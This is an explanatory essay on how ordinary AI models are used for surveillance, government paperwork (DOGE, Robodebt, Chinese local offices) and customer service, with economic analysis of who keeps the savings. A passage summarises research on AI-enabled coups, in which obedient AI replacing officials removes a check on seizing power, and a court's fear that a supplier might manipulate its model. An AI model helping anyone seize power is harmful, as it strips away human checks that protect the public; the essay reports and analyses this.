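US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see what the department did with the model.

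Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI can automatically combine these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale, and that the law has not caught up.

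The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, WFMD reported. Parnell and Amodei could both be right if they meant different things by surveillance. Listening to everyone's calls would be illegal, but buying location records may not be. If the law did already forbid everything Anthropic wanted to rule out, the department would have given up very little by accepting the clause. The department objected to a supplier having any say. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over the department.

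Three days later President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that governments normally apply to firms tied to foreign adversaries, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because his department had relied on two laws.

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another AI vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label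 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it in defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

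Hegseth seems to have been partly right that he could replace Claude. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that it no longer used Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the department had not found Claude easy to give up. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Right after the ban, his department was still negotiating a contract and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". It also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CNBC reported that the military used the company's models in the Iran war after the talks had failed.

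Some of this reluctance may have come from the quality of the model, but switching is also slow for other reasons. Anthropic had to be vetted for 18 months before it could handle top secret work, and defence contractors had built Claude into their own products. A rival with an equally good model would still need clearance and have to fit into the same systems.

We learn less from the dispute about surveillance itself, because the department says it doesn't want to watch Americans en masse, so we don't know whether another supplier would have helped it do so. An agency that did want mass surveillance could use an open-weight model, which has no supplier to object and is, by the earlier estimates, about three to eight months behind the best closed models. If the leading companies refused to help, they would delay the agency by months if adequate AI is enough for the task, and for as long as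 they keep their lead if it isn't.

Refusing can also be very expensive. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned contractors who rely on Anthropic's models about legal risk and disruption. A company considering a similar restriction now has to weigh these risks, even if Anthropic eventually wins.

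### Data, law and officers

Once a cheap model is good enough, a state's power to watch people depends mostly on its other resources, starting with data. A foreign intelligence service with the same model as Unit 8200 can't search calls it hasn't intercepted. But anyone with enough money, including a private company or another government, can buy data from brokers. If surveillance power spreads beyond large states, it will probably spread through these records first.

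Law restrains some states much more than others. A US agency generally needs a warrant to listen to an American's calls, and the student records case shows that courts can undo a careless screening program. But courts usually act only after the harm and only if somebody sues, and people rarely learn that a model has flagged them. In April, the appeals court in Washington also refused to suspend the department's measures against Anthropic, partly because the country was at war.

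A state also needs people to act on what it finds. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989, in a country of about 16 million, and also had a large network of informants. Software could now do much of their reading and filing, but it can't search a flat or question a suspect. However, a government can delete a post, cancel a visa or freeze a bank account without sending an officer, so it could punish far more people in these ways than it could arrest.

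### What a better model might add

Amodei's argument about scattered records is a reason to think that better AI would still improve surveillance. A filter processes one post at a time, but profiling a person's whole life requires working out which phone, car, email address and bank account belong to the same person. If a profile depends on 20 links between records and each is right 95% of the time, only 36% of profiles are entirely correct. At 99% per link, 82% are.

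The best models may also have a larger advantage in following long conversations than in sorting single posts. Cheaper models tend to fall furthest behind on long tasks, as GLM-5.2 did when CAISI asked it to rewrite whole programs. People who are planning something may refer to it indirectly over weeks of calls, none of which looks suspicious alone. A model would have to remember who "the cousin" is and notice that he has changed his plans.

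The evidence for both is indirect. CAISI tested programming, and Amodei has some incentive to describe models as powerful because his company sells them. Anthropic itself thought Claude was not yet safe for mass surveillance, partly because it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Any agency could also limit its spending on the strongest model by using it only on the few thousand people a cheap filter has already picked out.

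## Government clerical work done by ordinary AI

Most government work begins as paperwork. Officials approve claims, renew contracts and award grants, and the volume of this work limits how quickly new leaders can change course. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. DOGE used language models, some of them cheap and outdated, to speed up part of this work.

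### Sorting resignations with Llama 2

That month DOGE sent federal employees an email titled "Fork in the Road", which invited them to resign by replying "resign". According to Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, which relays reporting by Wired, DOGE processed the replies with Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. DOGE ran the model locally, so no data went over the internet.

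Spotting a resignation takes so little ability that the newest model could have added almost nothing. A simple word search would have caught most resignations, and a model would mainly have helped with people who asked a question or wrote a paragraph instead. Mistakes would also have been noticed quickly, because anyone wrongly listed as resigning would have complained.

In February federal workers received an email asking them to list five things they had done in the past week. NBC Bay Area covered a reported plan to have AI assess the answers. Some employees suspected that Llama 2 was reading these too, but ITC.ua says there is no evidence of that. Any model or person would find it difficult to judge from five lines whether somebody's job is necessary. Health department staff also had good reason to write as little as possible, because the department had warned them that "malign foreign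 actors" might read the replies.

DOGE also rushed out GSAi, a chatbot for the agency that handles government buildings and purchasing. About 1,500 employees got it for general office tasks, and one thought it was about as good as an intern, according to Fortune (2025).

### Which veterans' contracts to cancel

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and has about 76,000 contracts with private companies. An order from Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no health care or government experience, joined DOGE's team at the VA on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version of a tool to flag contracts the next day. ProPublica later obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged.

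Lavingia's script gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's number and value. In a second pass, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for something the VA could cancel. He told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves, but he did not explain how a hospital works or which services the law requires.

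The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service as too far removed from clinical care. It flagged another contract on the assumption that it was for administrative support, though it had found no information about it. ProPublica found that this contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

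A newer model would have avoided some of these errors. It could have read whole contracts, since OpenAI's models at the time accepted more than 50 times as much text as Lavingia's script supplied. But the VA had already signed up for the older one. Lavingia didn't need a model to find the contract values, which were available in public databases. A better model would still have had the same vague instructions. When Lavingia's team revised these after mistakes, it only corrected cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

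Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. He gave the list to VA employees, and the department said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed every decision. Some employees told ProPublica they couldn't tell who made the final choice. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

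By June the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on Lavingia's list. One had paid for the upkeep of a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. The list was more than three times as long as the number of cancellations, so reviewers evidently didn't approve everything on it. The overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused any particular cancellation. In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, senators asked the VA's inspector general to find out whether it had.

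### ChatGPT finds reasons to end humanities grants

DOGE's work at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research in subjects such as history and literature, is better documented because grant holders sued. In deciding their case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the procedure from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

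NEH staff had rated grants from the Biden years by how closely they related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump had told agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee in his twenties, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked for a yes or no on whether it related "at all to DEI", and a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

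ChatGPT answered yes for a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses, a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, and research on China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Nobody told the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that the reasons came from ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare the projects whose stated reasons showed no connection to DEI, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused, and Fox sent out the termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

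The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, so ChatGPT's answers made little difference to which grants were cancelled. They didn't save much time either. Fox's spreadsheet held about 1,160 descriptions, which two people spending two minutes on each could have read in half a week. ChatGPT mainly supplied a written reason to put beside each grant. A more careful model might have been less useful to Fox, because it would probably have answered "no" more often.

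In May 2026, 13 months after the terminations, McMahon ruled that they had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to the law firm LCW, she ordered the government to withdraw the notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them. An earlier injunction had already frozen the terminations and protected the money.

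### Robodebt

The Australian government had already done serious harm with simple arithmetic. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its Department of Human Services looked for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period in question, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. The department required people to explain any mismatch and recorded a debt against anyone who didn't.

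Suppose a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. (These rules are invented, but the real ones also depended on fortnightly income.) Someone works for half the year at 2,000 dollars a fortnight, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other half.

| | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
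| Real income per fortnight | 2,000 | 0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due, judging by the average | | 50 |

If $b(y)$ is the benefit due at income $y$, $y_t$ the income the person really had in fortnight $t$, $\bar{y}$ the average, and $B$ the set of fortnights on benefits, the supposed debt is

$$D = \sum_{t \in B}\left[b(y_t) - b(\bar{y})\right] = 13 \times (500 - 50) = 5{,}850$$

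This person owes nothing. The method works only for people with a steady income, and many welfare recipients have casual or seasonal jobs. Even the best AI model could not have fixed the method, because a yearly total doesn't show in which fortnights somebody earned the money. Payslips show this, and a clerk with a calculator could have used them.

The scheme was still effective at collecting money. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government could deduct the money from later benefits, take tax refunds or draw on bank accounts, and few of the people it pursued were able to dispute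 its claims.

Robodebt was accurate enough to coerce people but far too inaccurate to support fair debt claims. Its errors did the government little harm at first, because the people who received the notices had to find and disprove them. If officials had needed to prove each debt before collecting it, income averaging would have been useless to them from the start.

The scheme continued even though tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging and the government had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful. It stopped in the month a class action began. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds, and the judge thought the evidence pointed to a massive blunder rather than officials knowingly breaking the law.

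A royal commission then heard 115 witnesses, according to Information Age. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The new evidence led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He held that the scheme's unlawfulness had certainly become clear by 2017 and noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

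The second settlement was A$548.5 million, so the two settlements together cost nearly as much as the scheme had collected. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which apparently includes the cancelled debts.

### DeepSeek in Chinese local government

Chinese local governments began adopting DeepSeek's open-weight models within weeks of the release of R1 in January 2025. In February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "digital employees" that would check the format of official documents, draft enforcement paperwork and pass residents' complaints to the right office. The district reported that the document checker was over 95% accurate and cut reviewing time by 90%. It made a human official responsible for each digital employee.

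A cheap model should do these tasks well, because an official can see at a glance that a heading is wrong or that a noise complaint has gone to the parks department. But the figures come from the district itself, which had good reason to report success when cities were competing to show that they used DeepSeek. Independent measurements of the benefit are scarce. A useful evaluation would compare offices with and without the system on how long residents waited for an answer and how often the answer was right.

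### Officials who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why replacing officials with AI could matter even if the work gets done just as well. A ruler needs soldiers to use the weapons and civil servants to carry out orders, and an order fails if enough of them refuse. The ruler can dismiss those who refuse, but needs skilled and willing replacements, which gives ordinary staff some power over what a government can do. AI that could do their jobs and obeyed only the ruler would remove this check. The paper calls for developers and governments to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power.

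Their argument is mainly about systems much more capable than the ones DOGE used, but the NEH case is a small example of the problem. The agency's chief information officer told a grantee that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening". Staff had no chance to refuse, because two outsiders had the spreadsheet, a source of reasons and a way to send the notices. The reading time suggests the two men could have managed without ChatGPT. Their authority over the agency was more important, and they had it in practice though not in law.

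AI can also make refusal riskier for the officials who remain. *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025) describes a report, based on unnamed sources, that DOGE's team was scanning employees' communications for signs of disloyalty. If the report is true, even a mediocre model might be enough, since staff who know about the scanning will be careful what they write.

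Robodebt is a reason to doubt how much protection the old check gave. The department still had its staff, and tribunals and its own lawyers had pointed out the problem, but the scheme ran for more than four years. Officials often go along with orders they think are wrong, perhaps because they expect someone else to be responsible. If officials rarely refuse, replacing them removes less protection than Davidson and his co-authors suggest, though it would still remove the rare refusal in an emergency, which they care about most.

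Commodity AI can already do a good deal of the reading, sorting and drafting in a government office, but it is much less clear that it can make whole decisions. The VA receives over two million disability claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one in early 2025. A pilot that used automation had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the department hoped to reach 30%. Deciding a claim means finding the medical records, working out what is missing and applying the law. An error at any step can make the decision wrong, so a better model may have an advantage for some time. Errors may also go unnoticed. FedScoop reported that the VA's inspector general found clinical staff using AI chat tools with limited means of monitoring mistakes.

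Adequate AI does more for a government that wants to stop programmes, refuse claims or collect money than for one that wants to provide a service, because cancelling a programme is much easier than running one. One person with a list can end a thousand grants in an evening, but a hospital whose lift-repair contract has been cancelled still needs somebody to repair the lifts.

Legal authority limits even this use of AI. DOGE lost the humanities case because Congress had never given it the power to decide, and a better model would not have changed that. But courts depend on records, and the 27 documents the government first gave McMahon did not mention ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more, including those that described the AI screening, only after she ordered a fuller search. Automated decisions can leave a better record than conversations between officials, as long as somebody keeps the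 prompts and answers and a judge can demand them.

People provided much of the rest of the evidence. Lavingia explained his code to reporters, a source gave ProPublica the list of contracts, and VA employees described how little time they had to object. A department that replaced most of its staff would have fewer people who could provide such evidence.

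## Customer service, and who keeps the savings

A customer service agent's work is much like an official's. The agent reads a request, looks up the account, finds the rule that applies and writes a reply. But unlike a government department, a company has rivals who can buy the same AI, so it may not keep the savings for long.

### Klarna's chatbot and its freelancers

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. After a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and that customers resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant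 to add 40 million dollars to its profit that year.

All of these numbers come from Klarna, though OpenAI repeated several of them on its own website. The figure of 700 agents is an estimate of work, so we can't tell from it how many people lost their jobs. It is also hard to reconcile with the 11 minutes. Each of the 700 would have had to handle about 3,300 conversations a month, or 20 an hour, which means nearly four at a time if each took 11 minutes. Many of the conversations were probably short questions that a person would have dealt with quickly, or the 11 minutes included waiting.

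Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again because its approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, 2025). He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost.

But Klarna kept the chatbot. According to Skinner (2025), a finance blogger, it hired the new agents only as freelancers and still planned to shrink its regular staff. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people logged in from home "in an Uber-type of setup". Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outsourcing. Siemiatkowski wanted every customer to be able to reach a person, so Klarna mainly changed who would take the conversations that its chatbot handled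 badly.

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 employees and had saved 60 million dollars, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). If the 60 million is the total since launch, it comes to about 35 million a year, slightly less than Klarna had forecast.

Klarna also credits AI for a much larger change. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, its revenue grew by 104%, while its operating expenses fell by 8% and its headcount by 49%. The fall in headcount is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks, because attrition alone could produce it. Siemiatkowski has said that about 20% of employees leave each year (Fortune, 2026). A company that replaces none of them for three years keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of its staff. AI may explain how Klarna could double its revenue with half the people, but outsiders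 can't check this. The chatbot probably explains little of the fall in headcount, because many of the agents whose work it took over were outsourced and may never have counted as Klarna's staff.

### Job cuts at Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, made a bigger claim in 2025, when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that its support staff had gone from 9,000 people to about 5,000. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* reports his claim that AI agents had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, and people about as many. He also said that the quality of service was unchanged, according to Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*. Salesforce sells Agentforce, the AI software it used, so Benioff had a product to promote.

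His numbers are hard to reconcile with an AI that takes only the easy questions. If the number of conversations stayed the same and the AI took half, Salesforce would need 44% fewer people only if the AI's conversations would have taken people about four fifths as long as the rest. Other possible explanations are that the remaining staff worked faster or that Salesforce had employed more people than it needed.

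The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took a case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Information Age reported that the bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted an "error".

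The bank might have spotted the problem in its own figures. Two thousand calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 people. Someone who spends 15 minutes on each call, including the notes, can take about 150 a week, so the bot would have freed only about 13 people.

The bank has since announced more job cuts, about 300 in February 2026 and 120 in April. The union said automation affected six of the 120, according to The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. In May the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that smaller teams would do some of the work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*.

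Around July the bank proposed cutting another 176 technology jobs. The union accused it of readvertising some of them in India, where the bank's staff had grown from about 3,000 in 2022 to 7,000 by mid-2025, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank cuts more tech jobs*. The bank denied the accusation. Outsiders can rarely tell from an announcement of job cuts whether the cause was AI, cheaper labour abroad or ordinary cost-cutting.

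### GPT-3 suggests replies to 5,172 agents

Better evidence comes from a company that let researchers study its records. In *Generative AI at Work* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) examined 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions from small American businesses about a large firm's software.

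The tool was a version of GPT-3 that its supplier had trained further on past support chats, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats. It suggested replies that only the agent could see, and agents followed about 38% of the suggestions.

The firm introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two trainers ran the introductory sessions and the budget covered a limited number of agents. Members of the same team therefore got it in different months, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The calculation works like the one for eBay's exports, but it compares agents instead of countries and adjusts for how long each agent had been in the job.

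| Agents | Change in issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| More than a year in the job | None |

With the tool, new agents performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents gained a little speed but lost a little quality. The tool's suggestions drew heavily on top performers' chats, so they probably contained little that the best agents didn't already know.

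Managers decided who got the tool first and might have favoured strong agents, which would exaggerate the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also studied a pilot of about 50 agents in which the firm assigned the tool at random. The results were similar, but the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group and had to compare the agents who got the tool with everybody else.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found much the same on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They gave randomly chosen agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats got shorter, customers gave better ratings, and the weaker agents gained the most, but the best agents got worse ratings and more of their customers had to come back.

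On average, though, Taobao's customers returned with the same problem within three days about as often as before. So people can like a conversation more even when it solves no more of their problems, which is a reason to be cautious about Klarna's satisfaction scores. The trial also makes Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries look less certain, although Klarna's chatbot replaced agents, while Alibaba's only assisted them.

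GPT-3 was one of the best models available when the software firm adopted it. By the time the journal published the study, the model was five years old, and a small business can now run a much better one on a gaming graphics card. Commodity AI is therefore easily good enough to help an inexperienced agent.

The study can't show at what point a better model stops helping, because it didn't compare models of different quality. Agents who got the tool later started with a more recently updated version and gained about as much in their first month as those who got it earlier, but the updates may have been too small to show whether a much better model would help.

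### Refunds, complaints and company rules

When a chatbot talks to customers directly, no human agent is there to reject its bad suggestions. Many questions are simple enough that this doesn't matter. In the software firm's chats, half of all conversations were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and even a new agent knows how to reset a password.

Mistakes matter much more when money is at stake. Klarna's forecast implied a saving of about 1.45 dollars per conversation, if the number of conversations stayed at its first-month level. Suppose a wrong answer about a disputed payment costs the company 500 dollars, in a refund it didn't owe or a customer who leaves. The chatbot then pays for itself only if it makes fewer than one such mistake in about 345 conversations. For a question about opening hours, it would pay for itself at almost any accuracy.

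Researchers test the harder kind of conversation with simulated customers. In tau-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in 2024, a model works as an agent for an online shop or an airline. It gets the company's rules and access to the order records, while a second model plays a customer who gradually reveals what they want. The test checks whether the records are right at the end, so a model that politely grants a forbidden refund fails.

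GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks. On the shop tasks, its chance of getting the same task right eight times in a row was below 25%. Newer models do far better, so these scores are a poor guide to what a company can buy in 2026. But a model that passes a task once may still fail it on another try, and a company that gets the same request from thousands of customers needs a model that passes every time. Long conversations are also harder, because small errors accumulate.

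A company can limit the damage by giving the AI only the simpler questions. On Taobao, customers first talk to a chatbot that chooses from a fixed set of actions, and they can go on to a person if it can't help. A cheap model is enough for the first stage. A better model is worth paying for if it can take over conversations that still go to people, which tend to cost more.

### Where a 30% saving goes

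Suppose several firms handle support cases for other businesses. Each case costs a firm 10 dollars, and competition keeps the price at 11. AI then cuts the cost by 30%, to 7 dollars, including what the firm pays for the AI.

| | Cost per case | Price | Profit per case | Customer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| The only firm with AI | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Any firm, once all have AI | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

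The first firm to adopt the AI can keep its price near $11 a case, because its rivals can't afford to go much lower. Once they adopt it too, firms undercut each other until profit is back to about $1 a case. A firm that handles a million cases a year and has an 18-month head start makes an extra $4.5 million before the saving goes to customers.

A firm with no rivals can keep more of it. Suppose the number of cases customers bring falls steadily as the price $P$ rises and reaches zero at a price $a$. With a cost of $c$ per case, the firm's profit is proportional to $(P - c)(a - P)$, which is largest at

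$$P = \frac{a + c}{2}$$

If $a$ is 20 dollars, the best price is 15 dollars when a case costs 10 and 13.50 when it costs 7. The firm keeps half the saving on each case and gives customers the other half because the lower price brings in more business. The split changes where demand behaves differently.

A 30% saving is more than the software firm got from its tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the tool would have let the firm do the same work in about 12% fewer hours. A chatbot that replaces agents may save more per case, but support is often a small part of what a company spends. Klarna expects to process roughly 150 billion dollars of purchases in 2026. If it passed on all of the 60 million dollars it says it has saved, its customers and shops would gain about 4 cents on every 100 dollars, which is too little to detect in prices.

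Klarna's results don't show a large gain from early adoption either. Klarna (2026) reported a third-quarter net loss of $65 million on revenue of about $1 billion. Its margin after processing, credit and funding costs improved by 32% in a year, but Klarna attributes this largely to the growth of its network and to lower credit losses. Any head start in chatbots was also short. In 2025 more than 12,500 companies were already building on Agentforce, according to CX Today's *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, though firms often take years to change how they work.

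### What a rival can't buy

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why innovators often fail to profit from their own inventions. If others can easily copy an invention, most of the money goes to whoever owns its complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force or a trusted name. The British company EMI, for example, invented the CT scanner but left the business within about a decade. Besides the scanner, hospitals needed training and servicing, which larger medical equipment suppliers such as General Electric could already provide.

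In customer service, anyone can rent an office or a server, but competitors don't have Klarna's customers or the software firm's large archive of its agents' chats. Salesforce has an advantage because many companies already keep their customer records in its software. A competitor with an equally good model would still need access to those records, so Salesforce can probably charge more than the AI costs to run.

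Most model suppliers have a weaker position on routine questions. Zouhar's team paid about a fiftieth of a cent to translate a short text. At that price, a chat that needs a hundred times as much reading and writing would cost about 2 cents, compared with the 1.45 dollars Klarna expected to save. If many suppliers can answer the question well enough, competition should push the price of a chat toward 2 cents.

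If only one supplier's model could be trusted with disputed refunds, that supplier could charge much closer to what a human agent costs. How the savings are divided therefore depends partly on how much room for improvement cheaper models leave, and the supplier of the best model can expect high margins only on conversations that those models handle badly.

### Pay, and call centres abroad

Klarna's regular employees seem to have done well. According to Fortune (2024), Siemiatkowski promised them faster pay rises in return for help in using AI. Mukherjee reported in *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue* (2026) that by early 2026 average pay had risen by 60% since 2022. With 49% fewer people, the total wage bill would have fallen by about 18%, so about three fifths of what Klarna saved on departed employees would have gone to those who stayed. That share is probably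 an overestimate, because average pay also rises when low-paid people leave. The outsourced agents whose work the chatbot took over were presumably not included in the pay rises.

Support agents have less to bargain with. Managers at the software firm told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and that agents may have earned more after the tool arrived. They warned that firms commonly raise bonus targets when too many people hit them. The best agents may have lost the most bargaining power, since new recruits could now use what the tool had extracted from those agents' chats.

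Job losses are hard to see in this industry because people leave so often. By industry estimates, about 60% of agents quit or lose their jobs each year. A firm that needs 12% fewer hours can stop hiring for about ten weeks without dismissing anybody, and the people it would have hired never find out.

Most of the agents in the study were in the Philippines. The tool improved everyone's written English, but it helped Filipino agents more than American ones, which makes it easier for American firms to move support work to the Philippines. Chatbots that answer customers on their own have the opposite effect, since a company has no reason to send routine questions to Manila if software can answer them for a few cents.

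Companies that employ their own agents can sometimes find them other work. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that could handle about 47% of customer inquiries and retrained many of its call-centre staff as interior design advisers, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Ingka could do this because it also sells furniture. A contractor in Manila that only answers questions for other companies has no such work to offer its agents. When a client needs fewer questions answered, the contractor loses the income and the client keeps the savings.

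## Open-source investigators and small states

*Open-source intelligence* means findings drawn from data that almost anyone can find or buy, such as satellite images, ships' signals, videos on social media and company registers. Journalists, campaign groups and governments that can't afford spy satellites all use it. Open-source investigators search large amounts of material, much as police and censors do, but most of them have no power to punish anyone.

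### Finding ships that don't report their position

Many ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter that broadcasts their name and position, mainly to prevent collisions. Rules on who must use AIS vary by country and vessel size, and crews fishing illegally often switch it off or broadcast a false position. Global Fishing Watch tries to find these ships. Google and the campaign groups Oceana and SkyTruth created it, according to FISHBIO's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing*.

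Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared AIS signals from 2017 to 2021 with free radar images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European Space Agency satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a metal ship reflects it strongly, so it looks like a bright spot on a dark sea. The team flagged a point as a possible ship if

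$$x > \mu + n\sigma$$

where $x$ is the point's brightness, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the sea around it, and $n$ is a threshold between 14 and 24 that the team adjusted as the satellites' images changed. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) then rejected false alarms and estimated each ship's length. It needed only about 12,000 labelled examples and was right 97.5% of the time.

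Next the team had to work out which of these ships had been broadcasting. A satellite rarely passes at the moment a ship sends its position, so they used a year of AIS data to estimate where a ship of a given type and speed would probably be some minutes before or after a signal. They scored each possible pairing of a signal with a radar spot:

$$\text{score} = p \times L_{detect} \times L_{match}$$

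Here $p$ is the probability of finding the ship at that spot, $L_{detect}$ is the chance that the radar would have picked it up, and $L_{match}$ measures how well the broadcast length matches the estimated length. The team calculated that about 17 million broadcasting ships should have appeared in the images and set the cut-off to produce that many matches. They counted the unmatched ships in the images as untracked.

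A final model distinguished fishing boats from other ships with about 90% accuracy. The images are too coarse to show nets or cranes, so the model used the ship's length and maps of its surroundings, including water depth, distance from port and temperature. Paolo and colleagues concluded that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of other vessels.

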